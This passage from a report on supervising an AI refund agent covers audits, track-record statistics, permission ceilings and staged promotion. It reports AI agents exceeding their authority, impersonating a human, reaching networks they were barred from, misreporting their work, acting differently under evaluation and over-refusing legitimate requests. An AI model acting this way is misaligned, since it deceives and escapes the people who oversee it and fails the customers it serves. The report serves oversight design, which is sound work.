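To judge whether payments were justified, someone has to examine individual cases, for example by asking for photographs or inspecting a returned lamp. The shop can't do this for every refund, but it can select some at random. Suppose the agent makes 20 false reports in a month, and the shop audits each of its actions with a probability of 5%. The chance that the audit includes at least one false report is

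1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

| Share of actions audited | 1 false report | 5 false reports | 20 false reports | 100 false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Random audits are good at revealing frequent errors but poor at finding a single serious one. A 5% audit would find only one of the 20 false reports on average, so staff would have to search the log for similar cases. The shop would need to audit about 14% of actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report.

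These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false report she examines. If she recognises only half, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 64% to about 40%. She would do even worse if she relied on the agent's explanation instead of the original records. Software outside the agent should choose the sample after the actions are complete, so that neither the agent nor a dishonest customer can predict which cases she will examine. The shop can also audit large refunds more often, since errors in them cost more.

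### When checking afterwards is too late

Finding a mistake reduces the loss from it only if the shop can still undo the action. If an error has probability p and costs V, checks find a share d of errors, and the shop recovers a share r of the cost of those it finds, the expected loss is

pV(1 − dr)

Suppose 2% of $80 refunds are wrong, checks find 90% of the errors, and the shop recovers 75% of the money lost to the errors it finds. The expected loss per refund falls from $1.60 to $0.52. But if the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the shop cannot recover the information, so even perfect detection leaves that loss unchanged, though it can prevent the next one. Shavit and colleagues therefore advise that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that require approval.

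Actions can often be reversed only for a limited time. A payment the shop could cancel at noon may be impossible to cancel by the next morning, so a nightly reconciliation could find the error too late. The shop can extend the limit by delaying some actions. It might release refunds only after the evening's checks, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or move deleted records to an archive that the agent cannot empty. Honest customers would wait longer for refunds, but staff would have time to stop a mistake before it became permanent.

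In the $80 example, checking afterwards removes about two-thirds of the expected loss, so approval does better only if it catches more than two-thirds of the wrong refunds. In the study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, reviewers caught 76% of unsafe requests with the best screen but only 45% with a short description, so a poorly informed approver could prevent less loss than good reconciliation. When an email would disclose a customer's address, even an approver who catches 45% of unsafe requests prevents more harm than a perfect audit the next day.

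## When an agent should be given more authority

If staff audit the refund agent for long enough without finding anything wrong, the owner will want to raise its limit, because every refund that waits for a person takes staff time. Whether a clean record justifies this depends on how staff compiled it and on what the agent would do with the extra authority.

### Who would widen authority, and why

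Much business advice treats an agent as a new employee who earns responsibility by proving reliable. Shajari accepts the comparison but adds that the agent must not judge the evidence for its own promotion. Shajari would also extend each kind of authority separately instead of using one trust score. A trading agent might earn permission to buy small amounts of widely traded shares but still be barred from borrowing money.

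Such a progression could end in full autonomy. Mitchell and co-authors (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users give up control. Tomašev and colleagues say, more tentatively, that people may never choose to trust agents with moral decisions, which full autonomy would require, because current agents are so poor at making them. These objections don't rule out raising a refund limit from $50 to $100, but they matter if each successful step becomes the reason for another, with no stopping point.

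Andon Labs gives agents wide authority early and watches what fails. Observer quotes its founders as saying that AI-run businesses are coming anyway and that they would rather run one first, "while monitoring every interaction". Petersson considers the failures useful information about how far off full automation is. This approach can reveal in weeks what a cautious scheme might take years to discover. But Andon Labs is in the business of learning about agents, whereas an ordinary shop gains little from a loss that teaches it how agents fail. The failures can also affect outsiders. When the café agent Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a human priority.

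A model's intelligence might also justify more authority. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though this isn't always affordable. OpenAI's article doesn't explain how to tell when a model is intelligent enough, so a shop would still have to test its agent.

### What a clean record can prove

The argument from a track record runs roughly as follows:

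1. Staff checked n of the agent's cases and found no failures.
2. They would have noticed a failure if there had been one.
3. The cases were independent of each other, and future cases will resemble them.
4. The agent will stay the same.
5. Its failure rate is therefore low enough to justify more authority.

If premises 2 to 4 hold, statistics can determine how low the rate is likely to be. An agent with failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through n cases without a failure. Setting this to 5% gives

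p ≈ 3/n

If an agent handles n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, often called the rule of three. For example, 300 cases without a failure support the claim that the rate is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of producing such a record.

Only checked cases count, and a 5% audit covers just 35 of the 700 refunds the agent settles alone each month.

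| Checked cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 35 checks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8% | 1 month |
| 300 | 1% | 9 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 years |

The shop can't add the other 665 refunds just because nobody complained about them. If auditors recognise only half of the wrongful refunds they examine, the upper bound doubles.

One failure need not rule out a promotion, since one failure in about 475 cases also supports a failure rate below 1%. But the owner has to set the rule before counting starts. If the shop begins a new run of 300 cases after every failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

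### Where the argument fails

If 2% of claims are attempts to deceive the agent, the 300 clean cases include only six attempts. An agent that resisted all six could still fall for as many as 39% of such attempts, at the same 95% confidence level. The overall failure rate stays low only while attempts are rare. If word spread and attempts rose to 20% of claims, wrongful refunds could reach about 8% of all claims. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that evidence of competence does not establish resistance to manipulation. A deceiver who knows that the limit rises after clean months can also wait until it is higher.

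An agent also faces different cases when the stakes are higher. If it has only handled refunds of up to $50, a false claim could have gained someone at most $50. Someone claiming $500 has more reason to prepare convincing evidence. Shajari describes a similar gap between simulated and real trading. Success with simulated money can support claims about an agent's strategy, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent's own orders move real prices, or about irreversible losses.

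After a model update, the record may no longer describe the agent in use. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an earlier permission out of date, including a new model, a new tool, a new subagent and outside text that the agent stores as a lasting instruction. In their example, a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failed test saves untrusted output as a rule for later work, and the changed agent keeps the permission that the user gave to the earlier one. A permission can also become outdated when the agent stays the same but its task changes, because the same mistake is more serious when releasing code than when testing it, or when paying refunds than when drafting them.

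A newer model may do better on one test and worse on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because they come from different situations. OpenAI based its test on a known incident, and a model will probably do well on a test for a failure its developer has worked to correct.

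We also learn almost nothing about rare, very large losses from small samples. In the earlier example, each claim had a one in 100,000 chance of a $1 million mistake, so a run of 300 cases would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 300,000 clean cases, or 36 years at 700 a month, even if staff checked every refund. The shop cannot wait that long, so it should prevent such losses with a hard limit.

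Finally, the agent may help write its own record. Zhang and Zhang point out that test results and error rates often come from the session that would gain authority from them. The shop should therefore base promotions on payment and courier records.

### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang would let an agent's authority grow with evidence, but only below a ceiling set in advance. They write this as

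P = P_proposed ∩ B

where P is the authority the agent holds now, P_proposed is the authority that the software would give it on current evidence, and B is the ceiling. The symbol ∩ means that the agent receives only what is in both. Suppose the shop's owner sets a ceiling of $200 and starts the agent at $50. The software can lower the $50 limit at any time and raise it when the agent meets conditions the owner chose beforehand. However good the record, the limit stays at or below $200 unless the owner grants a new ceiling.

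The owner also lists the changes after which the permission remains in force. If the provider replaces the model and the list doesn't include that change, the software suspends the permission before the next refund, even one of $10. This check is separate from the ceiling because an agent that nobody has evaluated could still make a small payment.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected action can exceed a ceiling set by the user, provided that:

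- every such action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot control
- the monitor never underestimates what an action will do
- agents never pass on authority beyond a ceiling the user set

The proof doesn't cover whether a customer deserved the refund.

It also matters who produces the evidence for a promotion. If the agent can produce it, an attacker who controls the agent could use that to climb every step up to the $200 ceiling. The lower steps may reduce the average loss, but only the ceiling is a firm guarantee, so the owner should set it as if the agent had that much authority from the start. For a tighter guarantee, the shop must require something the agent can't supply, such as an independent evaluation or a new approval from a person.

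### Authority that lapses with its evidence

Shajari's system reduces an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority no longer applies, even if the evidence is still valid. For example, a test of last year's model remains a genuine result after the shop changes models, but it doesn't apply to the agent the shop now uses.

The software records what each piece of evidence depends on. When something changes, it finds the affected evidence and determines which claims about the agent are still supported. It then applies the principal's policy to set new limits, always within the principal's ceiling.

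A new model, new instructions or a new skill can trigger a reduction in an agent's authority. So can a failed security control, outside conditions beyond those the agent was tested in, or monitoring that finds the agent has started to follow instructions in untrusted text. Shajari would let a single severe oddity justify intervention, but would not treat every oddity as proof of failure.

Shajari tested the system on a trading agent with a ceiling of $30,000 per order and permission to place orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the simulated market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered, the software removed the agent's permission to trade real money, even though the agent itself had not changed. The agent could then only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, which needed a person's approval. When the market returned to normal, the old evidence applied again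 and the software restored the agent's authority. The software also reduced the agent's authority when its model was replaced, but not when the colour theme of a dashboard changed.

In another test, a more risk-tolerant policy still allowed real orders of up to $5,000 on the same evidence. The limit therefore depends on both the evidence and the accepted level of risk, which somebody has to decide.

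How an agent regains authority depends on why the authority lapsed. If conditions changed only temporarily, the old evidence can apply again once they change back. If the model changed, the principal usually needs new evidence, unless the old tests explicitly cover the new version.

Shajari did not test gradually promoting an agent that starts with little authority. The system also responds only to changes it observes. It would detect a new model more reliably than a new trick spreading among fraudsters, so the shop still needs audits and a total budget.

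### A staged scheme for the refund agent

The shop could combine these ideas in four stages. The figures below are illustrative and based on the earlier mix of 1,000 claims a month. Each daily budget is about three standard deviations above the average day's honest refunds.

| Stage | Refunds the agent may pay alone | Daily budget | Real proposals that staff must check before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
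| 1 | None | None | None, but the payment software must reject test refunds above each limit |
| 2 | Up to $50 | $850 | 300 for up to $50 |
| 3 | Up to $100 | $1,600 | 300 for $50 to $100 |
| 4 | Up to $200, the ceiling | $2,200 | 300 for $100 to $200 |

Before the agent is allowed to decide larger refunds, it proposes them while staff still make the decisions, so each promotion is based on claims of the size it would cover. Staff must check the proposals against original records. To pass, the agent must make no wrongful proposals in 300 cases, or at most one in 475 if the longer run was chosen beforehand. If staff check every proposal from the start, 300 cases take about two weeks for the smallest refunds, six weeks for the middle range and four months for the largest.

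Before each promotion, the shop should also hire people to try to deceive the agent. If 60 attempts all fail, the upper bound on their success rate is about 5%. If 2% of ordinary claims are attempts to deceive the agent, successful deceptions would then make up less than 0.1% of claims. Establishing the same bound from ordinary claims would take 3,000 claims with no successful deception. This smaller test is enough only if the testers are at least as skilled as real deceivers, and the shop should give them new stories before each promotion.

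Most current agents would probably fail this test, judging by He and colleagues' scam simulations. GPT-5.4 with an extra safety instruction would have about a 70% chance of passing, but it also refused more than half of legitimate requests. The entry test therefore also needs a limit on how many honest claims the agent can reject, or the shop will promote an agent that is safe because it refuses most legitimate requests.

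The shop also needs grounds for taking authority away:

| Event | Immediate response | What restores authority |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions or tool | Return to stage 1 | New tests and newly checked proposals |
| Two wrongful refunds in a monthly audit of 35 | Drop one stage | Passing that stage's entry tests again |
| The daily budget runs out | Stop payments | A member of staff finds the cause |
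| Conditions outside the tests, such as a courier strike | Staff decide the affected claims | Normal conditions return |
| An invented approval or an attempt to get around a refusal | Suspend the agent | The owner investigates and decides |

The audit rule allows for chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time would produce two or more wrongful refunds in only about 5% of monthly audits, while one that fails 5% of the time would do so in about half. An invented approval is more serious than an ordinary mistake because it undermines the control, so one is enough to trigger the rule.

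Shajari suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion, with a waiting period to stop authority from moving back and forth. This makes sense for refunds because the shop can lose the day's whole budget if it demotes the agent too late, while a late promotion only takes some staff time. But frequent model updates could make the scheme unworkable. If the provider changed the model every two months, the agent would never complete the four months of checks for stage 4. The shop could keep using an older version where the provider allows it. It could also run the new model on stored claims with known correct outcomes. The shop would quickly find new mistakes this way, but it wouldn't learn how the model responds to new deceptions.

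### Agents that leave their scope unprompted

The limits described so far mainly suit an honest but gullible agent, which stays within its authority unless it makes a mistake or somebody deceives it. An agent may also go beyond its task without being prompted by an outsider. Mona, for example, impersonated an employee although no applicant, supplier or customer had suggested it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model behaved in tests. It sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Mint reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks,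 and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, a trade-off that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described.

Persistence is useful when a courier's website is slow, but dangerous when the payment software has refused a refund and the agent looks for another way to pay. If the software blocks every attempt, the shop loses nothing and its financial records look clean, so the shop should count blocked attempts as part of the agent's record. A single request for $120 under a $100 limit may be an ordinary error, but repeated attempts after a refusal are evidence that the agent doesn't treat the limit as binding.

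A model that recognises every false story could still exceed its instructions to finish a task, and a more capable model may find gaps in the controls that its predecessor missed. This problem could therefore remain even if greater intelligence makes models resistant to social engineering, as OpenAI expects. The owner of such an agent should assume that it may use any permission it can reach, including those its task does not require.

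Operators also have to withdraw authority quickly. Mint describes a separate incident on September 20, when an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A refund agent could spend its entire daily budget in that time, so software should suspend payments at the first serious alert instead of waiting for a person to read it.

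OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The release doesn't mean the problems were gone. OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

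The card also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when someone is evaluating it. Shajari acknowledges that this can mislead a system like his, because a genuine, current test result may overstate how well an agent behaves at work. The shop should therefore give more weight to the real claims that staff check than to staged ones, and send the testers' stories through the same channel as customers' messages. Even then, an agent might behave differently once it can pay without approval, so the first weeks after each promotion need more audits than the months before it.
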